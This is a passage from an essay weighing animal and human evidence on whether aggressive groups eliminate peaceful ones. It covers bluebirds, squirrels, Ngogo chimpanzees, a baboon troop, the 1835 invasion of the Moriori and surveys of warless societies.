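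Blanco‐González, López‐Rull and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing conflict and coexistence*, watched monk parakeets, an introduced South American species, at feeding stations in 27 parks in Madrid. Parakeets and pigeons attacked each other, and parakeets intimidated magpies, but parakeets and sparrows hardly ever clashed. Yet sparrows were scarcer where parakeets had more nests. The parakeets may not be the cause, but if they are, counting attacks would not reveal the harm. Eleven native species were also breeding in 48% of the 252 parakeet nests the team surveyed, and tree sparrows were among the most common. Nobody knows yet how well the chicks raised in these nests do.

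### Getting there first

A species that loses every fight can also survive by moving into empty habitat faster. Many animals live in patches of habitat that fires, floods or bad winters sometimes empty. Ecologists model this by tracking the share of patches each species occupies, not the number of animals.

Suppose each occupied patch empties at a rate of 0.1 a year. Settlers from each of the aggressor's patches reach 0.2 other patches a year, at random, and take over any patch where aggressors don't already live. If the aggressor holds a share p of the patches, it gains 0.2p(1 − p) a year and loses 0.1p. Gains equal losses when p is 0.5, so the aggressor fills half the patches.

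The weaker species can settle only in empty patches, so half its settlers fail when it is rare. It also loses patches at a rate of 0.1 when they empty and another 0.1 when aggressors arrive (0.2 × 0.5). To grow, its colonisation rate c must satisfy 0.5c > 0.2, so c must exceed 0.4. Even though it never wins a fight, it would permanently hold about a sixth of the patches if c were 0.6.

How much faster it has to be depends on the surroundings and on the aggressor:

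| Rate at which patches empty | Aggressor's colonisation rate | Share the aggressor holds | Rate the weaker species must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 25% | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 75% | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 67% | 0.9 |

In this model, unlike in Schmookler's parable, the weaker species can survive by fleeing for as long as new empty land keeps appearing. But the last row supports his point about better transport. When the aggressor's colonisation rate rises by half, the weaker species needs a colonisation rate more than twice as high to survive.

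### Bluebirds after a fire

Two species of bluebird in the northwestern United States come close to this model. Both nest in holes but can't dig their own. Forest fires create good habitat for them by clearing undergrowth from the areas where they hunt insects and leaving dead trees in which woodpeckers make holes. The habitat lasts up to 30 years, until the forest grows back.

Mountain bluebirds usually reach burned land first. Western bluebirds arrive later, but they are more aggressive and take over territories. Mountain bluebirds fight for nest holes too, so they aren't peaceful, but they tend to lose. They persist in the region by settling land that has burned more recently.

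The western bluebirds then become less aggressive. The males that colonise new land are aggressive birds that have travelled far from where they hatched. Over the following years, milder males that stay close to home replace them. One reason is that aggressive males put less effort into caring for their young. Aggression helps a male win a large territory while there is still land to take, but once western bluebirds hold the land, males that care more for their young have the advantage.

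Duckworth, Belloni and Anderson found in *Cycles of species replacement emerge from locally induced maternal effects* that mothers also contribute to the change. Sons from eggs laid late in a clutch grow up less aggressive and less inclined to leave. In 106 clutches from six Montana populations, mothers in recently colonised areas, where western bluebirds were still sparse, laid more of their male eggs late. Mothers in crowded areas laid more of them early, which produced the aggressive sons that leave and colonise the next burned patch.

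The mothers seem to respond to the supply of nest holes. Duckworth and colleagues followed one population for ten years while adding nest boxes, so holes became more plentiful even as the number of bluebirds grew. The laying order changed with the number of boxes, not the number of bluebirds. In a separate experiment, females with spare holes on their territory faced 0.65 attempted takeovers an hour from other birds, compared with 1.75 for females with only one hole. Females with spare holes nearby also put less male hormone into their eggs, though this result comes from only 20 clutches.

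This case complicates the pessimistic argument. The aggressors win the land but don't stay aggressive once they have it, so a biologist who arrived 15 years after the fire might find mild birds there and not realise that their ancestors took the land by aggression. But the change comes too late for the mountain bluebirds that have already lost their homes, and the crowded population soon produces new aggressors.

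Western bluebirds do not displace mountain bluebirds everywhere. *Switch to a Novel Breeding Resource Influences Coexistence of Two Passerine Birds* (2017) reports that on burned land, mountain bluebirds stayed numerous for at least ten years after western bluebirds arrived. The rapid takeovers happened where people had put up nest boxes. Across five nest-box sites, the western bluebirds' share rose at three, showed no clear trend at the fourth and fell at the fifth.

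To test whether box spacing mattered, the researchers placed boxes 75 to 100 metres apart in some lines and 150 to 200 metres apart in others. Over the years, a western bluebird pair replaced a mountain bluebird pair in a box 30 times, and the reverse happened 11 times. Mountain bluebirds were more common where the boxes were further apart, as one would expect if western bluebirds crowd them out, but this was true only in the middle of each line. The researchers had expected mountain bluebirds to do best at the ends, where they have fewer neighbours.

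The researchers also tested whether cold weather explained the differences between sites, since mountain bluebirds live at higher altitudes. It didn't, because cold spells harmed the young of both species about equally and altitude didn't predict which species gained. Mountain bluebirds raised a slightly higher share of their chicks overall, which may reflect a trade-off between fighting and raising young. The researchers suggest that on burned land, where natural holes vary a lot, western bluebirds may take the best holes and leave the rest to mountain bluebirds. Nest boxes are identical and evenly spaced, so there are no poorer ones to leave.

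### Squirrels, a virus and pine martens

Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels in most of Britain and much of Ireland, with little need to fight them. People brought greys from North America in the late 1800s and early 1900s. Greys compete with reds for food and carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely makes greys ill but kills most reds that catch it.

In the equations, disease can turn a decline into extinction. If competition for food alone gave the greys an effect of 0.8 on the reds, the reds would fall from 100 to 38 and stay there. If infection raised that effect to 1.3, they would disappear. The greys also keep the virus circulating when reds become scarce, whereas a disease that infected only reds might die out. The greys displaced the reds without being aggressors in any useful sense. Similarly, a people that avoids every war can lose its land if its neighbours bring a disease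 to which it has no resistance.

Red squirrels have nevertheless regained a good deal of territory in Ireland because of the pine marten, a tree-climbing relative of the weasel that eats both red and grey squirrels. People had killed so many martens that by the 20th century the species survived mainly in western Ireland and the far north of Scotland. Grey squirrels therefore spread through woods where one of their main predators was missing. Martens began to recover after gaining legal protection in the 1970s and 1980s.

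Twining, Lawton and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control*, combined Irish surveys from 2007 to 2019. Over those 12 years, the pine marten's range tripled, the red squirrel's range grew by 52% and the grey squirrel's range shrank by 41%. Grey squirrels disappeared from 85% of the ten-kilometre squares where they had lived alongside martens in 2007.

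The likely reason is that martens catch greys more easily than reds. Red squirrels evolved alongside martens, but greys didn't and don't seem to take the right precautions. Many island species died out because they were naive about predators, but here the naive species was the invader. The surveys recorded only where animals lived, so they can't prove that martens caused the change. But greys declined most in the midlands and the south, where martens and reds were expanding fastest. Separate studies in Scotland and Northern Ireland also found fewer greys and more reds where there were more martens.

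Martens give red squirrels outside protection even though they also eat them. The reds still benefit because they lose less to the martens than they gain from having fewer greys around. They got their woods back without becoming more aggressive, but they needed people to stop killing martens, and in places without martens they are as vulnerable as before.

### The Ngogo chimpanzees

Rival species can differ in size, diet and immunity as well as in aggression, so it is hard to tell which difference decided the outcome. Rival groups of the same species are more alike. The chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, provide the best evidence from any wild animal that killing neighbours benefits the attackers.

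Between 1998 and 2008 they killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area northeast of their territory. In 2009 they began using that area as their own. John Mitani and colleagues reported in 2010 that this expansion added 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%, to the group's territory.

More land is only an evolutionary advantage if it leads to more surviving offspring. Fifteen years later, Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after it:

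| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Infant's chance of dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Offspring surviving to age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

The last row is a projection, since no female spent her whole life under either set of conditions. Wood and colleagues estimate that, allowing for the number and ages of the females, a female was 2.3 times as likely to give birth in a given year after the expansion as before it.

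They checked several other explanations. The forest's fruit supply had been rising over the long term, but trees bore no more fruit in the three years after the expansion than in the three years before. Females often conceive sooner after losing an infant, but fewer infants were dying, so this couldn't explain the extra births. The group also didn't have more females who were free to conceive.

Even so, this evidence comes from one group and one expansion, with no other group to compare over the same years. Because the numbers are small, the infants' risk of death before the expansion could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 21 times the risk afterwards. If the years before the expansion were unusually bad, some of the improvement would have happened without it.

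The extra food from 22% more land also seems unlikely to have cut infant deaths by four-fifths on its own. Wood and colleagues suggest that the Ngogo males may also have made their own infants safer by weakening their neighbours, since chimpanzees often kill the infants of other groups. Hobbes used the word "anticipation" for subduing others to make oneself safer.

The victims were also chimpanzees, whose males patrol their borders and kill outsiders when they can, so they were not a peaceful population. Ngogo differed in its size. It had 154 members soon after the expansion, which made it one of the largest chimpanzee groups ever recorded. The death rate it inflicted on its neighbours was an estimated 1.5 to 17 times the rates from violence between groups in hunter-gatherer and small farming societies. That comparison is uncertain because, as *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* cautions,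 nobody knew exactly how many chimpanzees lived in the neighbouring group. Ngogo is good evidence that aggression benefits strong groups. It can't show whether a peaceful group of the same size would have done worse, because there are no such groups of chimpanzees to compare.

### What became of the winners

The alliance that won the territory has since broken up. According to The New York Times (2026), the Ngogo chimpanzees had always formed loose clusters, whose males patrolled and fought together to drive the neighbours out. In June 2015 researchers saw two of these clusters begin to avoid each other. By 2018 they were separate groups with separate territories, and UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) reports 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central group.

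The Western chimpanzees then began killing their former companions. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) reports 24 attacks between 2018 and 2024, which killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants. These deaths amount to about 3.4% of the Central group each year, more than 30 times the typical rate for chimpanzees. The true number is probably higher, because other animals disappeared without explanation. The attacks continued in 2025 and 2026, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*.

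The attacking Western group was smaller than the Central group. Larger groups normally win, but Arizona State University's *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026) describes the Western group as more cohesive. Through targeted attacks, the Western group reversed its disadvantage in numbers and drove the Central group out of much of the land they had once shared, despite the Central chimpanzees' years of experience in killing outsiders.

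Researchers disagree about why the group split. Aaron Sandel, who led the study, thinks changing relationships may be enough to divide a group. Several adults died in 2014, including males who may have linked the clusters, and a new male took the top rank in 2015. An epidemic killed 25 more chimpanzees in 2017. Michael Wilson, a primatologist who wasn't involved, accepts that relationships mattered but asks what made them change, and suggests competition for land or food. Sandel's first impression is that food wasn't short, though his team is still checking.

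Another possibility is that Ngogo had become too big to stay together. If so, the conquest may have contributed to the split, because the births that followed it made the group larger. This is speculative, since the group was already unusually large before it and groups can split for many reasons. Still, within ten years of taking the land, the winners had begun to divide into rival groups, and one was soon killing members of the other. This points to a weakness in the pessimistic argument, which assumes that the aggressor stays united and keeps its gains.

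Chimpanzee groups rarely split permanently. Genetic evidence suggests that it happens about once every 500 years, and the only earlier report comes from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, where males from one faction killed all six males of the other. Critics have long objected that researchers at Gombe fed the chimpanzees bananas, which might have made them more violent. Nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo, so feeding can't explain the violence there.

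Bonobos are as closely related to people as chimpanzees are, but they treat their neighbours very differently from the way chimpanzees do. Their groups often spend long periods together. Bonobos can be aggressive, and *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* reports one deadly case, but such violence is much rarer than among chimpanzees. Bonobos show that an ape species can survive for a very long time without regular killing between groups, but not whether it could do so beside chimpanzees, because the Congo River keeps the two species apart.

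### A baboon troop that stayed calm

Peaceful habits can also disappear without a battle, when aggressive outsiders move in. Male baboons leave their birth troop at adolescence and join another, so a calm troop constantly takes in males who grew up in rougher troops. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Robert Sapolsky and Lisa Share, 2004) describes what happened in one such troop.

Sapolsky had studied the Forest Troop, a group of baboons in Kenya, since 1978. In the early 1980s a neighbouring troop was living off the rubbish dump of a tourist lodge, and about half of the Forest Troop's adult males went there in the mornings to fight for a share. These males were more aggressive than the others and spent less time socialising. Then contaminated meat from the dump gave them tuberculosis, and they all died. This left the troop with milder males and about twice as many females as males.

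A decade later, the surviving males were gone and every adult male had come from elsewhere since the outbreak, yet the troop was still unusually calm. Males still competed for rank, but the top ones seldom bothered those far below them. Males and females groomed each other more than in an ordinary troop nearby or in the Forest Troop before the deaths. Low-ranking males also showed fewer physical signs of stress.

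The newcomers can't have inherited these habits from the survivors. Sapolsky and Share considered whether calmer males chose to join, whether new males copied the residents, or whether the troop's treatment of them brought out gentler behaviour. Their evidence mostly supported the last explanation, especially the way females treated new males. Females in the Forest Troop were harassed less and so were more relaxed around strangers. They first groomed a new male after about 20 days on average, compared with 78 days elsewhere.

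The simplest rival explanation is the shortage of males. With two females for every male, there may be less to fight over, and any troop with that ratio might become calmer. One troop can't show whether this explanation is right, and the researchers didn't observe it closely between the outbreak and the early 1990s, the period when most of the newcomers must have been adjusting.

The Forest Troop is a counterexample to the idea that aggressive newcomers always spoil a peaceful group. New males arrived a few at a time and joined residents who already behaved differently, much like defectors entering a population of reciprocators. They gained more by fitting in than they could have by fighting everyone. An invading troop would have been different because its members would have brought their own companions and habits. The calm males also hadn't defeated the troop's original aggressive males,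 who died of tuberculosis that reached only those who had gone looking for a fight.

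## The Moriori and the invasion of 1835

In late 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes landed on the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, in less than three weeks. The Moriori who lived there could not win over the newcomers a few at a time, as the Forest Troop did. They had outlawed killing centuries earlier, and they decided to keep their law. By 1862, nearly all the Moriori who had been alive at the landing were dead. People who believe pacifism is fatal probably cite this case more than any other.

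Most accounts come from people with an interest in the outcome. The fullest official ones are two histories that the New Zealand government (the Crown) negotiated separately, one with Moriori and one with the invaders' descendants. Both are part of settlements of claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs. The two histories agree on more than one might expect.

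### Nunuku's Law

According to Moriori tradition, two related tribes came to the islands by canoe and went on fighting there until a leader called Nunuku-whenua stepped between them. The *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020) between Moriori and the Crown gives the terms of his law. Men could still settle quarrels with wooden staffs, but they had to stop when anyone drew blood. Fathers handed their sons the old weapons, explained that these could kill, and had the boys put them back on the altar as a promise never to take a life. Moriori ostracised those who broke the law.

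Nunuku's Law therefore controlled fighting and banned killing. The elders of 1836 held that the ban applied even under attack, which comes very close to unconditional peace.

Nobody knows exactly how long the law had lasted. Davis and Solomon, writing in New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, date it to 24 generations, or about 600 years, before the invasion. They also report research suggesting that Moriori reached the islands only around 1500, in which case the law could have lasted little more than three centuries. Even that is a very long time for some 2,000 people to live without war, though no outsiders came to exploit them during that period.

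Their isolation ended in 1791, when the crew of a British ship shot a man named Tamakaroro in a misunderstanding over fishing nets. The elders thought Moriori were partly to blame and devised a ritual for greeting visitors. Sealers came next, bringing new diseases and destroying the seal colonies that had given Moriori food and winter clothing. Some of the ships had Māori crew members, who told people at home about the islands. Schmookler's claim that better transport eventually exposes every refuge fits the Chathams well.

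### The landing and the council

The invaders, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, came from Taranaki on New Zealand's North Island, but years of war had driven them south to Wellington. According to the *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* between Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri and the Crown, they prepared carefully and took 70 tons of seed potatoes, 40 muskets and a cannon. (Wharekauri is the Māori name for the main island, which Moriori call Rēkohu.) A British ship, the *Lord Rodney*, carried about 500 of the migrants in November and another 400 in early December. Many arrived ill, and the Moriori fed them and nursed them back to health.

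Moriori and the Crown agree that the migrants meant to take the land and expected little resistance. This is the hardest fact for defenders of unconditional peace to answer, because the Moriori's peacefulness helped make their islands the target, as well as leaving them exposed once the attack came.

The newcomers soon began walking the land, their customary way of claiming it, and killed a few Moriori who resisted. In early 1836 about 1,000 Moriori met at Te Awapātiki, on the east coast, and debated for three days. (Davis and Solomon write of 1,000 men, but a population of around 1,700 would hardly have had so many.) The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that Moriori outnumbered the newcomers two to one. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, urged them to obey Nunuku's Law, which the elders regarded as a covenant with the gods. The meeting decided to offer peace and a share of the land.

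It is unclear whether the newcomers ever received this offer. Solomon (2020), in *Moriori*, a lecture to New Zealand Quakers, says they spurned it. Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri and the Crown say only that the newcomers heard about the meeting and moved at once to seize the whole island. They may have feared that 1,000 people were planning an attack. The newcomers attacked as soon as the Moriori returned to their villages. A clear offer might not have helped, because in Fearon's bargaining model an attacker who expects to win without losses has no reason to accept less than everything.

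Rakatau, a Ngāti Mutunga chief, spoke openly about the conquest in court in 1870. He said the conquerors had caught everyone and killed some who ran away, and that "it was in accordance with our custom".

### Killing, slavery and disease

Māori accounts from the 1870s put the number of Moriori killed in 1835 and 1836 at around 300, or about a sixth of the population. The conquerors enslaved the rest, worked them to exhaustion, underfed them, and forbade them to marry or have children.

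In 1862 the surviving elders sent the governor a petition that listed the dead and the living by name. They put two crosses beside the names of people the invaders had killed and eaten, and one beside the names of those who had died of other causes, including *kongenge*, a deep despair. Solomon counts 1,561 names with crosses. Davis and Solomon give the same figure for deaths between 1835 and 1863, and add that many died of diseases Europeans had introduced and that only 101 Moriori remained in 1862.

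These figures imply a population of about 1,660 in 1835, of whom 94% died. The first killings account for roughly a fifth of the deaths. If the survivors of those killings had lived freely and grown in number by 1% a year, the population would have recovered in about 20 years.

The 1,561 deaths also include people who would have died by 1862 in any case. If 3% of a population like this died in an ordinary year, more than half of those alive in 1835 would have been dead by then. Normally their children would have replaced them. By preventing marriages and births, the conquerors stopped the population from recovering, whether or not they intended to eliminate it.

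The naturalist Ernst Dieffenbach estimated that epidemics in 1839 and 1840 killed about a third of the Moriori and a third of Ngāti Mutunga. If 300 Moriori died in the invasion and a third of the rest died in these epidemics, about 900 would have been left in 1840. By 1848 there were fewer than 300. Later epidemics may explain part of that fall, but hunger, overwork and the lack of children must have contributed a great deal. Disease would have killed many Moriori even if they had driven the invaders off, because sealers and whalers were already bringing it.

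### The protector that did not come

James Busby, Britain's representative in New Zealand, warned in 1836 that the expedition would probably end in the Moriori's "extermination or enslavement". The authorities in New South Wales, who were responsible for the region, did nothing. The Crown annexed the islands in 1842 without telling anyone who lived there, and its first official arrived only in 1855. Soon afterwards somebody offered him a Moriori slave. He declined, and later asked repeatedly for a European policeman, but the Crown did not send one.

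By then the killing had mostly stopped, because Māori Anglican teachers had reached the islands in 1841 and persuaded many of the conquerors to change their ways. For two decades this change of belief helped the Moriori more than any government did. Slavery continued until 1863, when a new magistrate proclaimed its end.

The case is therefore poor evidence that outside protection fails, since nobody provided any while it could have saved most of the population. Solomon cites a demographer's estimate that there would be about 20,000 Moriori today if the Crown had stepped in during 1842. That figure must be rough, because nobody knows how many were alive then.

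When the Crown finally acted, it confirmed the conquest. Most of the Māori on the islands went back to Taranaki between 1866 and 1868 to claim land there. By 1870 just under 100 Moriori and only about 20 Māori lived on the Chathams. That year the Native Land Court, which turned customary ownership into legal title, awarded more than 97% of the main island to Māori claimants, some of whom had returned for the hearing. Moriori received 4,100 of about 190,000 acres. They had claimed the land through their ancestors and their law of peace, but the court gave more weight to conquest before 1840 followed by occupation.

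The Moriori had outlasted most of their conquerors on the islands, and without the court's ruling they might have recovered much of the land. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims against the Crown, concluded in 2001 that they should have received at least half of the land.

### Would fighting have saved them?

The Moriori had their best chance before the second group landed, when they outnumbered the newcomers by more than three to one. But the newcomers were behaving peacefully and nobody on the islands knew their plans, so even a conditionally peaceful people would not have attacked them. Only a people willing to strike first could have used the advantage in numbers, which gives some support to Hobbes's case for anticipation.

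By the time of the council the newcomers had begun to kill, so a conditionally peaceful people would have fought. It is hard to judge how well they would have done. If about a third of the 900 newcomers were fighting men, only one in seven or eight of them had a musket, and muskets were slow to reload. But these men had been at war for most of their adult lives, and no living Moriori had ever fought a battle. Moriori also lived in scattered villages and chose their chiefs for skills such as fishing or catching birds.

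The Moriori's inexperience in fighting may have mattered more than the guns, but it can't count as a cause separate from Nunuku's Law, which produced it. They had kept their weapons on the altar for several centuries and had lost the ability to use them. This supports the pessimists, because a country that renounces all killing will find it difficult to reverse that decision when an enemy lands, whereas one that renounces only attack can still train an army.

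If the Moriori had resisted, they would probably have killed many invaders but not driven them out. But 94% of the population was dead by 1862, so fighting probably couldn't have ended much worse. The elders couldn't have known this, and they were also deciding what kind of people the Moriori would be if they survived.

The physiologist and geographer Jared Diamond made the case famous in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), which explained the outcome by geography. Māori and Moriori shared Polynesian ancestors, but Polynesian crops would not grow in the cold Chathams. The settlers there became hunter-gatherers, too few to support soldiers or full-time chiefs. Farmers in northern New Zealand became numerous and fought constant wars. On this view, the Moriori lost because they were few and poorly equipped, and they were peaceful partly because they lived in a small, isolated environment.

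Diamond is right to separate weakness from peacefulness, but the comparison is less simple than he makes it. The invaders' guns, potatoes and ship all came through contact with Europeans, not from the farming economy of their ancestors. Moriori were also not simply hunter-gatherers, since they planted and managed groves of kopi trees for the nuts. Critics such as the geographer James Blaut argue more generally that Diamond overstates the role of the environment and understates that of culture. The council supports their criticism, because geography doesn't explain why the elders won a three-day argument that the younger men might have won.

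### Tribes that fought

The effect of pacifism can be judged by comparing the Moriori with similar peoples who did fight. New Zealand had many such peoples at the time, because tribes that had bought European guns were attacking each other in what historians call the Musket Wars. The Taranaki tribes were among the victims. Ngāti Mutunga and their allies defeated an invading force at Motunui in 1821, but the raids continued. In the early 1830s raiders from Waikato, further north, captured the fortress of Pukerangiora and killed or captured between 1,000 and 1,500 people. This was at least three times the number killed in the invasion of the Chathams, even though the Taranaki tribes had weapons, forts and long experience of war.

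Readiness to fight did not guarantee survival in these years either. In 1836 a Ngāti Tama chief, Te Puoho, led a raid deep into the South Island, where Ngāi Tahu killed or enslaved nearly his whole party.

However, it may have helped people recover. Most of the remaining Taranaki people escaped south, and a few held out at home. Waikato never settled the land permanently, and in the mid-1840s it let many of its captives return. The Moriori had no unconquered relatives to shelter them or maintain a claim to their land, and their conquerors stayed for 30 years. Some of this difference is due to pacifism, but much of it is due to living on a small island, where a warlike people of the same size would also have had nowhere to go.

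The invaders were themselves refugees from violence. Unlike the fleeing tribe in Schmookler's parable, they found people already living in their refuge and became aggressors.

### What the conquerors' descendants dispute

*Special Factors (3) Relevant to Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri Settlement Redress* (McClurg, 2017) sets out the objections of the invaders' descendants to the usual account. McClurg was their lead negotiator with the Crown, so he writes as their advocate, as Solomon, a Moriori lawyer, does for the Moriori. McClurg mainly disputes *Moriori: A People Rediscovered* (1989) by the historian Michael King, which shaped most later accounts.

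King wrote that by the 1830s these tribes fought partly out of habit. McClurg calls this offensive and argues that every alternative to leaving carried a high risk of death or slavery. Ngāti Mutunga had fallen out with a powerful former ally after a war in 1834, and Wellington was crowded with other displaced groups. McClurg's argument convincingly explains why they left, but not why they had to enslave people who were willing to share the land.

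McClurg also accuses King of relying too heavily on Hirawanu Tapu, the Moriori leader who wrote the 1862 petition and had land claims to advance. King described the beating of slaves in the 1850s as typical. Tony Walzl, a historian who gave evidence to the Waitangi Tribunal, checked the letter King had quoted and found that the magistrate called such assaults exceptional and said the "better disposed" Māori condemned them. King seems to have been careless, at least about the 1850s, but the worst conditions came earlier, when no official was there to record them.

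McClurg accepts that about 280 Moriori died in the conquest and perhaps 400 in the epidemics, but denies that anyone planned to exterminate them. He notes that Waikato held Ngāti Mutunga captives as slaves for more than a decade in the same period, and that every Moriori family still on the islands also has Ngāti Mutunga ancestors. He also defends the 1870 land awards, calculating that they gave each Moriori about 80 acres. His calculation assumes a population of 52 Moriori. Moriori and the Crown put the population at just under 100, which would make each share about half as large.

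None of this changes the basic story of invasion, killing and enslavement, which McClurg doesn't deny. But it makes the invaders look less like natural aggressors and more like people whom war had made ruthless. They didn't stay ruthless, and many later supported Parihaka, a Taranaki settlement famous for its peaceful resistance to the Crown. Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri Iwi Trust's *Ratification Information Booklet* (2026) tells members that their people are "not simply villains in someone else's history".

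### A people who did not die out

For much of the 20th century, New Zealand schools taught that the Moriori were extinct. The 1916 and 1946 editions of a government magazine for children described them as lazy, stupid and inferior to Māori. According to a wider myth, the Moriori were New Zealand's first inhabitants and Māori drove them out to the Chathams. Some settlers' descendants used this myth to excuse the taking of Māori land. When a farmer named Tommy Solomon died in 1933, many people believed he was the last Moriori, but he had children, and Māui Solomon is his grandson.

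| Date | Moriori recorded |
|---|---|
| 1835 | About 1,700 |
| 1848 | Fewer than 300 |
| 1862 | 101 |
| 1901 | 31 on the islands |
| 2013 | 738 people who named Moriori as a tribe in the census |
| Recent tribal register | 1,732 |

The last figure comes from Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that negotiates Treaty settlements, and includes 860 children. The total is about the same as the population in 1835. Solomon thinks there may be 6,000 to 8,000 people of Moriori descent, many of whom don't know it. Past counts were low partly because families hid their ancestry because of the stigma. Most Moriori today also have other ancestors and live away from the islands.

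By 1900 Moriori had stopped speaking their language in daily life. Since a television documentary in 1980, their descendants have worked to revive it, along with their songs and tree carving. They bought back a 4,500-hectare farm and in 2005 opened a meeting place, Kōpinga Marae. A post inside lists the names from the 1862 petition but omits the crosses.

Moriori signed their settlement with the Crown in 2020, and Parliament made it law the following year. The settlement included an apology for the Crown's failure to end their enslavement, eight pieces of land and NZ$18 million. Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri signed a separate settlement in August 2026, also worth NZ$18 million. According to Te Tari Whakatau's *Summary of the historical background to the claims of Ngāti Mutunga* (2026), the two peoples' shared arrangements, including the future of the large central lagoon, are still under negotiation.

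They also still disagree about whether 1835 was a conquest. In a statement that Scoop published in 2025, Moriori organisations objected that the Crown's recognition of Ngāti Mutunga authority risked making the invasion look legitimate. They hold that nobody conquered them, because they never gave up their law or their claim to the land. It surely was a conquest in the ordinary sense, since the invaders took control by force and kept it. But the Moriori are right that losing the land did not end their peacefulness. They never became like their attackers, the outcome Schmookler thinks hardest to avoid, and they still regard the covenant as unbroken.

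Moriori today don't treat the covenant as a duty to give way. Solomon's essay *Moriori* (2019), on the myths about his people, describes their ancestors as former warriors who became "warriors for peace". In his Quaker lecture, Solomon quotes King's view that non-violence works only against an opponent who shares your conscience, and says that Moriori will no longer accept being treated as a doormat. They spent 25 years in courts and tribunals over fishing rights before agreeing to split them equally with Ngāti Mutunga. Courts can uphold a claim like this without anyone fighting for it, so keeping the covenant is far less dangerous now than it was in 1836.

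## Small-scale societies that renounced or avoided war

The Moriori are famous because of what happened to them in 1835, and few people outside the Chathams would otherwise know about Nunuku's Law. A fairer way to judge peacefulness is to look at societies of all kinds and ask how often they disappeared, starting with how long warlike ones usually last.

The best figures come from New Guinea, the island Schmookler suggested as a model for how the struggle for power began. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used anthropologists' records to estimate that 1.6% to 31.3% of groups there disappeared each generation, depending on the region. If a generation is 25 years, half the groups would disappear in more than a thousand years at the lowest rate and in less than 50 at the highest.

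These groups knew how to fight, so readiness for war didn't guarantee survival. But "disappeared" rarely meant that everyone died. Members of a defeated group often scattered and joined other groups. The Moriori had no neighbouring groups to join. The New Guinea figures give a baseline for warlike societies, but we can't tell from them whether peaceful ones would have disappeared faster.

### How rare are peaceful societies?

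The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley (1996), in *War Before Civilization*, argued that scholars had made early societies look much more peaceful than they were. He drew on three surveys:

| Societies surveyed | Rarely or never at war | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| 50 worldwide | 5 | Four groups that war had recently driven into remote refuges, and one Californian tribe that fought very rarely |
| 90 worldwide | 12 | Six minorities long ruled by modern states, three isolated farming peoples and three groups of nomadic hunter-gatherers |
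| 157 Indian groups in western North America | 21 | Fourteen that did raid or resist raids occasionally, and seven small bands in dry, remote country |

Keeley concludes that 90 to 95% of known societies have taken part in war. Pessimists can reasonably say their argument predicts this, but the surveys record which societies were fighting when observers described them, not which had already been eliminated. Peaceful societies might be rare because aggressors destroyed them, because they learned to fight, or because there were never many of them.

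The four groups of refugees are the most interesting entries in the table. After losing a war, they gave up their land and stopped fighting. Keeley prefers to call them defeated rather than pacifist, which is fair. Still, they survived by becoming less like the aggressor, whereas Schmookler expects the survivors of such an encounter to imitate it.

Fleeing is usually much easier for hunter-gatherers than for farmers. Many Shoshone and Paiute bands in the Great Basin left when raiders came. Farmers who flee leave behind their fields, houses and stored food, and may starve. Keeley thinks this is why peaceful farmers are even rarer than peaceful hunter-gatherers, and Schmookler had earlier said much the same.

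Distance also helps societies avoid war. Glowacki (2024), in *The evolution of peace*, cites a survey of Polynesia before European contact, in which the most peaceful societies had fewer than 1,000 people and lived over 100 kilometres from their nearest neighbours. The Polar Inuit of Greenland were so isolated that they didn't know other people existed until an explorer reached them in the early 19th century. They got on well with the Europeans and other Inuit who followed. This shows that a peaceful people can survive contact, but none of these visitors came to conquer them.

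### Warless but not gentle

Some societies that never go to war are still violent. In *Warless Societies and the Origin of War*, Kelly (2000) re-examined seven societies that David Fabbro had earlier chosen as examples of peace. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, one of the seven, the homicide rate between 1920 and 1955 was about 42 per 100,000 people a year, compared with 4 to 6 in a sample of African farming societies. In one Copper Inuit community, 9 of the 15 men had killed somebody.

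Rates like these are unreliable when populations are tiny. The figure for the Semai of Malaysia, about 30 per 100,000, comes from two killings in 22 years among 300 people. But even if the true rates were half as high, these societies would not be gentle by the standards of most modern countries.

Kelly argues that warless societies differ from others in how people respond to a killing. In these societies, the victim's relatives may do nothing or go after the killer. War begins when they regard any member of the killer's group as a fair target, which Kelly calls social substitution. He points out that this is odd, because a man whose brother has been murdered must find satisfaction in killing someone who wasn't involved while the murderer lives.

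The Gebusi of New Guinea show that frequent killing need not lead to war. They had a very high homicide rate, about 419 per 100,000, mostly because they executed people they believed to be sorcerers. In one case, a party of visitors clubbed a suspect to death. His relatives fetched their bows and began shooting, but his widow shouted that one death was enough, and the visitors shouted back that they had no quarrel with anyone else. The shooting stopped, and nobody took revenge later. Among people who practise social substitution, in which any member of a killer's group is a legitimate target for revenge, the dead man's relatives would probably have started planning a raid.

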